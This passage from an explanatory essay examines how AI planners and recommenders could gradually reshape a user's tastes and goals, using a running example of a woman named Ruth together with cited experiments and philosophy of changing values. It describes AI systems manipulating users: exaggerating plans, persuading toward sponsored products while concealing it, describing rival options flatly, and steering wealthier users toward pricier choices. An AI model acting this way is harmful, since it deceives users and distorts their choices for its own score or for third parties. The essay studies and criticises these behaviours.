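One proposed remedy is to train a system to consider only the near future, so that changing someone's tastes doesn't raise its score. In Ruth's case, a planner that adds up her ratings over two weeks gets 12 from home cooking and 11 from switching her, so it leaves her alone. Over three weeks it gets 18 from home cooking and 20 from switching, so it switches her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases in which a taste can change once and never changes back. If the planner can earn a higher average score after the change than it ever could before, a planner scored by current taste will make the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

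But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose Ruth gives honestly described plans a 6 every week. She gives the first exaggerated plan an 8, but then she trusts the planner less and gives exaggerated plans a 4 and honest ones a 3. A planner that looks one week ahead exaggerates every time and earns 44 points over ten weeks, when honest descriptions would have earned 60. Clickbait works the same way, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

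Another remedy is to penalise the system for moving people away from the path their tastes would have taken without it. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, the recommender that planned ahead did 35% worse on a measure of unwanted shifts than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with such a penalty. The penalised system still kept users engaged. But the penalty requires a good estimate of how each person would have changed anyway, and it would also discourage helpful influence, such as sending Ruth to the choir.

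### Learning from what she picks

A planner that learns from Ruth's choices can keep its lean without any help from its makers. She picks a concert, so next month it lists more concerts, so she picks them more often. The push-and-decay rule can include this by adding a *gain*, the extra push that each point of existing shift produces:

shift next month = (1 − decay + gain) × shift now + push

With the same invented push of 0.01 points a month and a decay of 1%, the shift after thirty years depends on the gain as follows:

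| Gain per month | Shift if every push favours concerts | Typical shift if the direction is random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| 1.5% | 10.0 | 0.59 |

If the gain is smaller than the decay, the shift still levels off, but at a higher point. If the gain is larger, the shift grows faster every month. In practice, habituation or the limits of the scale would stop it before it reached 10 points.

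In the last column, feedback can also create a direction where there was none. With a 1.5% gain, random pushes typically move Ruth more than half a point in thirty years, because the loop amplifies whichever way she happened to drift in the early months. Her friends might drift just as far towards pottery or football. This feedback would make each person's wants more extreme without making everyone's wants alike.

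A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform shows how a small push can keep having an effect after it ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long 2022 campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told people to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

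The campaign backfired. During that week, people in the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app in the small hours than the comparison group. The difference was still 3.6% eight weeks later. Their total daily time on the app rose by about 2% and stayed up to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. The recommender got new information from their responses to the bedtime videos and changed their feeds. Over the following eight weeks, games took up about 3.9% more of the recommendations than in the comparison group, and books about 2.4% less. The subjects that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. Live broadcasts, which the recommender didn't control, gained no viewers.

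On this account, the system changed more than the people did. A carry-over test might have found their tastes unchanged, although the researchers can't fully rule out that the campaign strengthened people's attachment to the platform. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone was better off. For Ruth, the result suggests that one unusual evening could affect her plans for months. But the effect on night-time use shrank over the eight weeks, so if there was a feedback loop, it was too weak to offset the decay.

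Conversation could make such loops stronger. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a feed mainly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to fit the user's latest objection. The chatbot can infer from what she says why she disliked a suggestion, and if it has memory, it can carry a mistaken assumption into later sessions. They call this closer connection between observing and influencing "feedback-loop tightening" and offer it as a hypothesis, without measuring its size.

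Conversation also makes a loop easier to break. A viewer has to scroll past many videos before a feed detects that she is bored, but Ruth can type "no more concerts for a while". She would first have to notice that she wanted a change. Until then, a planner that treated her silence as contentment would be taking her repeated choices, month after month, as evidence of an independent preference. Li and colleagues warn against this because earlier exposure may have produced those choices.

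### When someone pays for the suggestion

A seller who pays an AI planner to favor its products has a reason to keep the planner favoring them over time. Companies have started to experiment with sponsored content in chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well it might work. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

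| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

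*The last column is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.*

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but praise didn't predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The chatbots chose when to use these techniques, so the pattern doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choices. If they did, a planner could move Ruth towards concerts without overstating their appeal, by describing a concert vividly and listing the alternative as "a walk, weather permitting".

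People didn't seem to regret their choices much. Before learning the purpose of the experiment, they could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so the fall amounts to roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues stress that most people stayed with their choice. Each person made one choice in one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's taste in books changed.

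The sponsored books in the experiment were chosen at random, so nobody's taste would have drifted far in any one direction. Real sponsors choose what to promote. The influence of rival concert halls would partly cancel out, as Hayek expected of rival producers. But hardly anyone would pay the planner to suggest a walk or supper at home, so all the sponsors would push Ruth towards spending money, whichever hall she went to. Competition among sellers can therefore protect her choice between brands while doing little for activities that nobody sells.

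### A lean that follows her income

Some planners may steer users towards spending even when no seller pays for the recommendation. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to a user's profile and emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. The 32 users were fictional, and their requests didn't reveal what they could afford. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where the results were reliable.

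Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gap between wealthy and poorer users, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Across the models, knowing about the user raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones, so most of that gap came from recommending more expensive flights to the wealthy. The gap largely disappeared when the researchers blocked the agents from seeing financial details. Blocking other details, such as the user's job, mostly left it in place.

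A wealthier traveller may well prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that higher prices alone don't show that anyone was worse off. The stronger evidence comes from requests for the cheapest flight, where Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

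If Ruth gets a promotion at forty and her planner reads her email, its suggestions may become more expensive and stay that way for as long as she earns well. Restaurant meals would replace the suppers, and good seats would replace the cheap ones. She would get used to them, and the habit stock would make her old evenings seem dull. The models answered a single request each, so this extrapolates from one recommendation to twenty-five years of them. Ruth could partly protect herself by asking for a month that costs less than £60 rather than a "cheap" month.

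### Many people, similar suggestions

If different planners push wants in the same direction, switching planners won't change that direction. Priyanshu and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly gave the more expensive recommendations to the same users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. In the e-book experiment, the five models from different developers were about equally persuasive.

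These results concern whom the models steer and how well, but people who get equally expensive plans may still get different ones. Agreement between models on particular products would be stronger evidence of uniform suggestions. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* found that three assistants each had stable favourites, but the assistants don't necessarily share them.

Learning from many people at once could also make a planner's suggestions to them more alike. The video platform's recommender learns from everyone's behaviour together, so responses from people in the bedtime campaign may have slightly altered the feeds of those outside it. If a planner learns from millions of people that concerts are popular, it may suggest them to someone like Ruth before she has shown any interest. A shared bias like this would last longer than a personal one, because Ruth's objections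 would be a tiny part of what the planner learns from.

### Competition and better training

Competition between planners should correct some biases. An agent that offers a $336 flight to someone who asked for the cheapest is easy to catch, and its competitors have a reason to advertise that. People also dislike learning that a chatbot has steered them. In the e-book experiment, people who had used a chatbot were more likely to give up their book after learning about the promotion than people who had used the search page. A company selling a planner without sponsors could appeal to that dislike.

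But customers can only punish influence they notice, and they may prefer the planner that influences them more, as people preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the example of Ruth's ten dinners, the planner that switched her to takeaway scored 83 points and the one that left her alone scored 60. If she compared them by how much she had enjoyed her meals, she would choose the one that had changed her, so competition on satisfaction favours the same behaviour as training on satisfaction.

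Training a planner to be honest would rule out false claims, which were already rare in the e-book conversations. It wouldn't stop a planner from describing one option at length and another in a few words. The agent in the October 2026 trial of analysts had to make an honest case, and most analysts still sided with the option it favored. A stricter standard would require the planner to describe every option with the same care. The e-book experiment gives this standard some support. The chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised sponsored choices by only 4.4 points over the search page, a difference that could be due to chance.

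Companies could also train planners to serve people's long-term interests, and the leans don't seem technically inevitable. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-nano found the users' financial details but made little use of them. A planner that looked years ahead would also have a reason not to exaggerate, since losing Ruth's trust would hurt its later results.

Ruth's long-term interest is difficult to define because someone has to judge what is good for her, and her own judgment may change along the way. After ten weeks she loves takeaway and thinks the planner served her well, but she would not have thought so at the start. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any scoring rule can settle such disagreements, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one. A friend who thought Ruth would enjoy a choir might take her along once, tell her that the first few weeks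 are usually hard, and ask in the spring whether she wanted to carry on. A planner could do the same if its makers were willing to accept some loss in her ratings in the meantime.

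## How anyone could tell whether ends are still independent

If a planner had changed what Ruth wants, she would judge the change using wants the planner had helped to form. Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem. Sahoo starts from Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. But they use their culture's standards to decide what is worth resisting, so cultural drift "may never trigger the subjective experience of loss that would motivate resistance". Boycotts, public consultations and elections depend on people noticing a problem, so Sahoo wants governments to set rules before AI systems reshape a culture.

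### Would the change go unnoticed?

Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems displace people from making and passing on culture, and people can no longer recognise that this is happening. A change that people notice doesn't count as capture, so the definition can't show how often such changes go unnoticed. Sahoo gives an argument but no measurements.

People do notice some changes in themselves. For example, some people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues thought they used AI too much. Such regret is possible because a person's wants don't all change together. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes passing wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and broad values. Ruth could come to want more concerts while still thinking of herself as a loyal friend, and she might then dislike how seldom she sees Anna. The reflexivity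 problem would be complete only if the planner also changed the wants Ruth uses to judge her other wants.

Ruth can also compare herself with other people. If Anna still has friends to supper every week, Ruth may wonder why she stopped. The comparison works less well if Anna uses the same planner.

But Ruth will probably find it harder to identify the cause of a change in her wants than to notice the change. She could put her empty diary down to age or work. Similarly, the analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent that had influenced them.

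### Asking Ruth at thirty-five and at sixty-five

Five tests might show whether Ruth's wants are still her own. Suppose that three things have changed by the time she is sixty-five:

- She goes to six concerts a month, and the planner's owner earns a commission on the tickets.
- She loves singing in a choir. She had expected to hate it, but the planner suggested that she try it and warned her that the first weeks would be hard.
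- She no longer lists friends among her aims, because the planner rarely suggested evenings with them and she came to believe that everyone was too busy.

Most people would probably welcome the choir and worry about the friends, so a useful test should distinguish between them.

One test is whether Ruth at thirty-five would have approved. The planner couldn't have shaped her wants at that age, because she hadn't used it yet. She would have objected to losing her friends and refused six concerts a month. But she would have refused the choir too, so this test rules out anything she hadn't yet learned to value.

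The test is less restrictive if people can approve of changes to their own values in advance. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and expects that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Ruth could similarly write down at thirty-five that she would like to become more adventurous, but she can only name changes she can imagine.

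It is also unclear why her earlier self should always have the final say. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can make a binding promise to give part of his pension to charity. He wants this now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

The opposite test is whether Ruth approves at sixty-five. She approves of all three changes, but partly because they changed her. The same difficulty arises with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would later judge themselves better off, given full information and time to reflect. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who wants to remain childless until a government nudges them into adopting. They bond with the child and are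 glad they were nudged, but they are glad because of values the nudge produced.

People can approve afterwards of whichever of two opposite nudges they were given. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a discussion of a patient called Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor steers him. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that testing for later approval gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way.

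Requiring approval both before and after doesn't solve the problem. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. After becoming a parent, they value the two lives at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, but becoming a parent has left them with a life they value much less. A planner could have a similar effect on Ruth by encouraging her to compare her evenings with those of richer people. She might prefer expensive evenings both before and after, but enjoy all her evenings less afterward.

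### What she would want without the planner

After thirty years, there may be no answer to what Ruth would want if she had never used the planner. She would have got ideas from friends, newspapers or another planner instead, and any of these could have led her to a different job or city.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, define the lasting effect of AI use as the difference between a person's state after one history of use and her state after another. Nobody can observe both histories in the same person, so researchers have to compare group averages. They might find that people like Ruth go to two more concerts a month on average if they use her planner, but they couldn't tell whether it changed Ruth. An average effect of zero could also hide large changes, if the planner drew half its users towards concerts and the other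 half away.

*Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the appropriate comparison might be with a human tutor, so it needn't be with people who use no AI. The paper also acknowledges that a person's path without intervention may be a bad standard if it includes addiction or discrimination. If Ruth would have become a gambler without the planner, we can't fault it just for changing her. A test that rejected every change from that path would also reject the choir, because she would never have tried singing without the planner.

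### Telling her the cause, or changing her planner

Another test, suggested by Christman's account of autonomy, is to tell Ruth how each want arose and see whether she keeps it. Learning about the commission could make her reject her taste for concerts. She might keep or reject a want that arose from losing her friends. She would probably still want the choir, since the planner told her honestly what to expect.

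Ruth would need an accurate history for this, and the company might not know why its planner favored certain options. Her reaction could also be misleading. Pettigrew points out that people who learn that someone is steering them may choose something else so as not to feel duped. If Ruth gave up concerts out of annoyance and missed them a month later, her taste for them was more her own than her reaction suggested.

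She could also switch for a year to a planner that favours free evenings at home. If she stops caring about concerts, the old planner had been sustaining the taste. If she still wants them, the taste may be independent of the planner, or the old planner may have created a taste that fades slowly. If an induced shift faded by 1% a month, 89% of it would remain after the year. The test therefore detects wants that need continual support, but it cannot detect induced wants that last.

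| Test | Six concerts a month | The choir | No longer listing friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would have approved at thirty-five | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| She approves at sixty-five | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She would want it without the planner | Probably fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| She keeps it after learning how it arose | Fails if she objects to the commission | Passes | Uncertain |
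| She keeps it after changing planner | Passes if the taste fades slowly | Passes | Passes unless the new planner leads her back to her friends |

In these examples, only learning the history clearly distinguishes the choir from the concerts, but that test also depends most on what the company knows and is willing to reveal.

### Being better off when tastes change

Economists have a related problem because they usually count people as better off when they get more of what they prefer. A central result of welfare economics is that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. If the market also changes people's preferences, it is unclear which preferences to use in judging who has gained.

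According to Albert and Hahnel, a rule known as the Robbins Principle discouraged economists from asking where preferences come from. Herbert Gintis was among the few who did ask, and he argued that endogenous preferences make the main theorems of welfare economics false. His *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972) discusses work, education and consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' wants should direct production. Robert Pollak, who had modelled habits, joined the debate. Albert and Hahnel think that changing preferences cause less trouble for the theorems than some of these economists believed, but they find the consequences more disturbing when an economy falls short of the best outcome. If a planner undervalued suppers at home, Ruth would at first lose some pleasant evenings, and later she might also lose her taste for them.

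Some economists judge a choice by what people want to want. *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics* builds on this approach, which Amartya Sen, Albert Hirschman and David George used for cases where people's choices conflict with their moral values. If Ruth wishes she cared less about concerts, that wish counts against her choice to attend them. But a planner might influence such wishes too.

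The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. She argues that people can't know how much they would value a life they haven't lived. Her examples are major events such as becoming a parent, whereas Ruth would change through hundreds of small choices and might never face one big decision to think over.

Pettigrew proposes that when someone makes a choice, she chooses on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. She gives each self a weight and takes the average of their values. Suppose someone who is considering adoption has these values:

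| | Staying childless | Becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Value now | 12 | 8 |
| Value after adopting | 4 | 128 |

If the present self has a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼, becoming a parent scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. Staying childless scores 12, because the person's values won't change if they don't adopt. Adoption therefore scores higher, even though the present self prefers to remain childless. In the example where both lives seem worse after parenthood, the same weights give parenthood 99 and childlessness 120, so the average correctly rules out a choice that the person would have approved both before and after.

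The method is less reassuring when someone profits from creating the later values. In the adoption example, it favors parenthood whenever the future self gets more than one-thirtieth of the weight. A planner that made Ruth adore concerts could tip the calculation toward concerts just as easily. Pettigrew allows people to give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien, and none to one whose values are morally abhorrent. But a love of concerts isn't abhorrent, and the calculation doesn't account for whether a taste came from a friend or a sales campaign.

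Pettigrew thinks that someone may also owe weight to the wishes of a past self whose sacrifices benefit her now. If Ruth gave up holidays in her thirties so that she could later spend time with her friends, she has a reason at sixty-five to consider that aim before spending the money she saved on concerts.

Many people haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew discusses whether to nudge someone to raise her pension contribution from £140 a month to £200. The answer depends partly on how much she cares about herself in old age, which she may never have thought about. If Ruth's planner presented the options, it could influence how much weight Ruth gives her future self, as well as her choice. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

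### Limits on a planner's influence

Since no single test is sufficient, another approach is to restrict how far a planner can move someone's wants. The bounded-influence rule in *Constructive Alignment* is meant to do this by limiting both the size of each change and the total change.

The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far a person's path may be from the baseline path at any moment, which is much stricter. A planner with a push of 0.01 points a month would never break a cap of 0.05 points on each month's change, but in the sixth month it would break the same cap on the distance between the paths, even with 1% decay.

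The cumulative limit adds up the difference at every step, so a shift of 0.1 points that lasts ten months counts the same as a shift of 0.5 points that lasts two. But both limits use averages over the ways a person's wants might develop. If a planner is equally likely to draw Ruth towards concerts or away from them by the same amount, the average difference is zero and the rule allows it, however far she ends up moving.

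*Constructive Alignment* proposes four other conditions, which would apply to Ruth as follows:

- Inner coherence means that the planner shouldn't create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, her goals and her deeper commitments. Six concerts a month would be a problem if they left no time for the friends she still cared about.
- Reflective endorsement means that she shouldn't regret her path when she looks back at the end. This is approval at sixty-five again, so it is circular.
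- Epistemic integrity means that the planner shouldn't worsen factual mistakes that affect what she wants. It would have to avoid encouraging her belief that her friends were too busy.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the planner should keep her options open when it isn't sure what she wants. It might vary her plans instead of assuming that she wants more concerts.

The conditions could cover some of one another's weaknesses. Ruth might happily endorse a life without friends, but the rule about factual mistakes would still count against the planner. The conditions aren't ready to use, however, because *Constructive Alignment* leaves open how large the limits should be, how to measure wants and which baseline to use.

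Sahoo proposes measurements for whole societies. One is the share of social time people spend with each other instead of with AI. Another is the diversity of culture that AI systems produce, compared with the diversity of human culture. Citizens' assemblies would help set the standards, and a large enough fall in any measure within 12 months would trigger a review.

A slow decline might not trigger this rule. If the trigger were a fall of five points in a year and a measure fell four points every year, it would lose 40 points in ten years without a review. Sahoo also proposes a minimum level for diversity, which would help. But if human culture became less diverse too, the comparison could show no problem while both declined, and Sahoo accepts that the standard would then need adjusting.

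### Writing ends down before the planner arrives

Ruth could keep a simpler record by extending the blank-page test. Before using a planner, she would add to each aim an example of what it means to her. "See my friends" might mean an evening of talking with Anna. She would also list which changes she would welcome and which should worry her. Once a year she would stop using the planner for a few weeks, write a new page without looking at the old one, and ask someone who knows her to help compare the two.

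The examples matter because she might keep the same words while their meaning narrowed. If she still wrote "see my friends" but gave a concert with strangers as her example, she could see the change. She couldn't tell from the comparison whether the planner had caused it, but she would have a reason to ask.

Writing down an aim could also change it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people's preferences depend partly on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price something. Writing about her friends every year might remind Ruth to see them, so in a study, the comparison group would have to write the same pages.

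### What longer studies measure

Researchers use "long-term" loosely. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives one week as an example of a long evaluation. It also warns that people in a short study may rate a tool highly because it is new.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, a paper by researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind, call for measures and datasets that follow people over long periods, and for training methods that take long-term effects into account. They compare three ways of studying AI use:

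| Method | Advantage | Main difficulty for long-run questions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Can show what caused a change | Usually last weeks; people drop out or behave differently because researchers are watching |
| Records of ordinary use | Show what people do in real life | Can't establish causes; companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Can explore risks without exposing people | Become less realistic over long periods |

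The longest trial they cite lasted 12 weeks. They also point out that people's goals change over months for reasons unrelated to AI, whereas most evaluations assume those goals are fixed. One of their proposals is to estimate psychological changes from what people write to a chatbot. That would need care in Ruth's case, because her messages respond to plans the planner has already chosen for her.

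Two other studies show why the comparison group matters. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that several changes in how people interacted with AI over time came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. Without a group using an unpersonalised model, the researchers might have attributed all of these changes to personalisation. Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot trial in which the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effects, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavier use may have caused those outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

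The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* is a randomised trial planned to last several months, part of a project running from January to December 2026. It tests whether prolonged use of AI changes how people see, help and harm one another. For example, friends may seem less capable beside a system that always has an answer. Such an effect could help explain why someone like Ruth might see less of Anna, but the trial focuses on how people view and treat others, not on their goals.

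A few studies already test people after taking the AI away. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment with 86 medical students, some of whom trained with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of case. When those students later worked alone, they repeated its mistake, though they did slightly better on other cases. The experiment concerns judgment, not wants, but the same procedure could show whether people keep choosing the kinds of options an AI system favored after they stop using it.

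### A study that could detect slow change

One possible study would recruit people about to start using a planner and randomly give them one of three versions. The first would favour ticketed outings, the second would favour free evenings, and the third would change what it favoured every month. Everyone would get a useful planner, and comparing the first two versions would give researchers twice as large a difference to detect. Participants would agree in advance to use a planner that might favour some options, without knowing which.

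Some participants would stop using the planner after one year and others after three. For the year after stopping, each group would choose from neutral lists without the planner. Researchers would measure what participants liked, what they sought out and what they wrote on a blank page, both when they stopped and a year later. Comparing the two groups would show whether a change fades more slowly after longer use, as it seemed to in the energy study.

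The planner should also stay the same throughout. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends periodic tests without AI, or with a fixed model, so that researchers don't mistake a change in the system for a change in the person.

The invented push of 0.01 points a month gives an idea of the numbers involved:

| Decay per month | Difference between the groups with opposite leans after three years | Difference a year after stopping |
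|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 points | 0.54 points |
| 10% | 0.20 points | 0.06 points |

*Invented push, on a ten-point liking scale.*

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.54-point difference, researchers would need about 160 people in each group. This assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and that people's first and last ratings correlate at 0.5. If only a third of participants finished, each group would have to start with about 500. Detecting a difference one-tenth as large would require a hundred times as many people.

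Showing that nothing important had changed would be harder. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two groups are the same. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then show that any real difference is probably smaller than that. If they chose 0.2 points, they would need about 1,300 people in each group at the end.

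They would also need a separate measure for ends. Readers who didn't know which planner each participant had used could record whether friends were still among the aims written on the blank pages. If 80% of one group and 70% of the other listed friends, detecting the difference would take about 290 people in each group. The readers should check the examples as well as the aims.

Friends who use different versions could spoil the comparison by sharing the suggestions they receive. Researchers could reduce this by assigning whole circles of friends to the same version, but they would then need more people. A change across society would be harder to detect, because if everyone began to value convenience over company, the two groups might still show no difference. Researchers would then have to compare places that adopted planners at different times, using records of what people wanted before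 the planners arrived.
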